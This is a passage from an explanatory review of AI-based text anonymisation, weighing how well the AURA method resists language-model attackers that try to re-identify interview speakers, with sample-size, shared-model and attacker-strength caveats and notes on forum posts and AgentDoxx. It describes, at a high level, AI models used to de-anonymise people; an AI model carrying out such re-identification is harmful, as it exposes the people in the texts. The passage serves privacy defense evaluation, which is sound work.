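Lison and Anderson reply that this attack is less pressing than a search, because it requires the full text of the originals, while a search may need only a few remembered phrases. Their argument is reasonable for interviews and medical notes kept on a protected server, but it doesn't apply to forum posts that appear in a summary, because the originals are online.

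### How far to trust AURA's result

AURA's figures are the best so far for a method that keeps a text usable, but they come from only 53 interviews. Even where an attacker identified nobody, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends to 6.7%, and for seven identifications it runs from 5.5% to 25.3%. The main comparison also has no figures for the unedited transcripts, so some of the apparent protection may be chance, as with the edits in AgentDoxx. When Li and colleagues repeated 51 attacks on rewritten transcripts, the outcome changed in three of the same-day repeats and four of the later ones.

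AURA also has things in common with the attackers. Two of them are OpenAI models, as is GPT-4.1, which ran one of the three best versions of AURA. Li and colleagues answer that the other two versions, which used open Qwen models for the rewriting and a DeepSeek model for the initial search, did about as well against all three attackers. This is a good reply to the worry about shared models, but AURA's own search agent worked from the same instructions as the attackers, so AURA had in effect been prepared for the attack used in the test. Someone who approached the transcripts differently, or who knew that AURA had generalised them, might notice clues that it had never listed.

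The attackers were not the strongest available either. Wen and Li used the newer GPT-5.6 Terra in the AgentDoxx experiments, but nobody has yet reported testing it on AURA's output. None of the attackers knew the speakers personally.

Of these methods, only differential privacy offers a formal guarantee, as the researchers all acknowledge. Yang and colleagues propose that developers instead report how well a method withstands current models, and update it as attackers improve. Staab and colleagues are more optimistic. They found that larger models were better at both rewriting and guessing, so progress in AI should improve defenses as well as attacks.

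That argument works only for text that an editor still controls, because nobody can recall a published transcript and rewrite it with a better tool. Li and colleagues recommend that organisations test a text against several attackers before releasing it and tell participants about the remaining risk. They also suggest a more modest use for AURA, in which it only marks risky passages and a person decides what to do with them.
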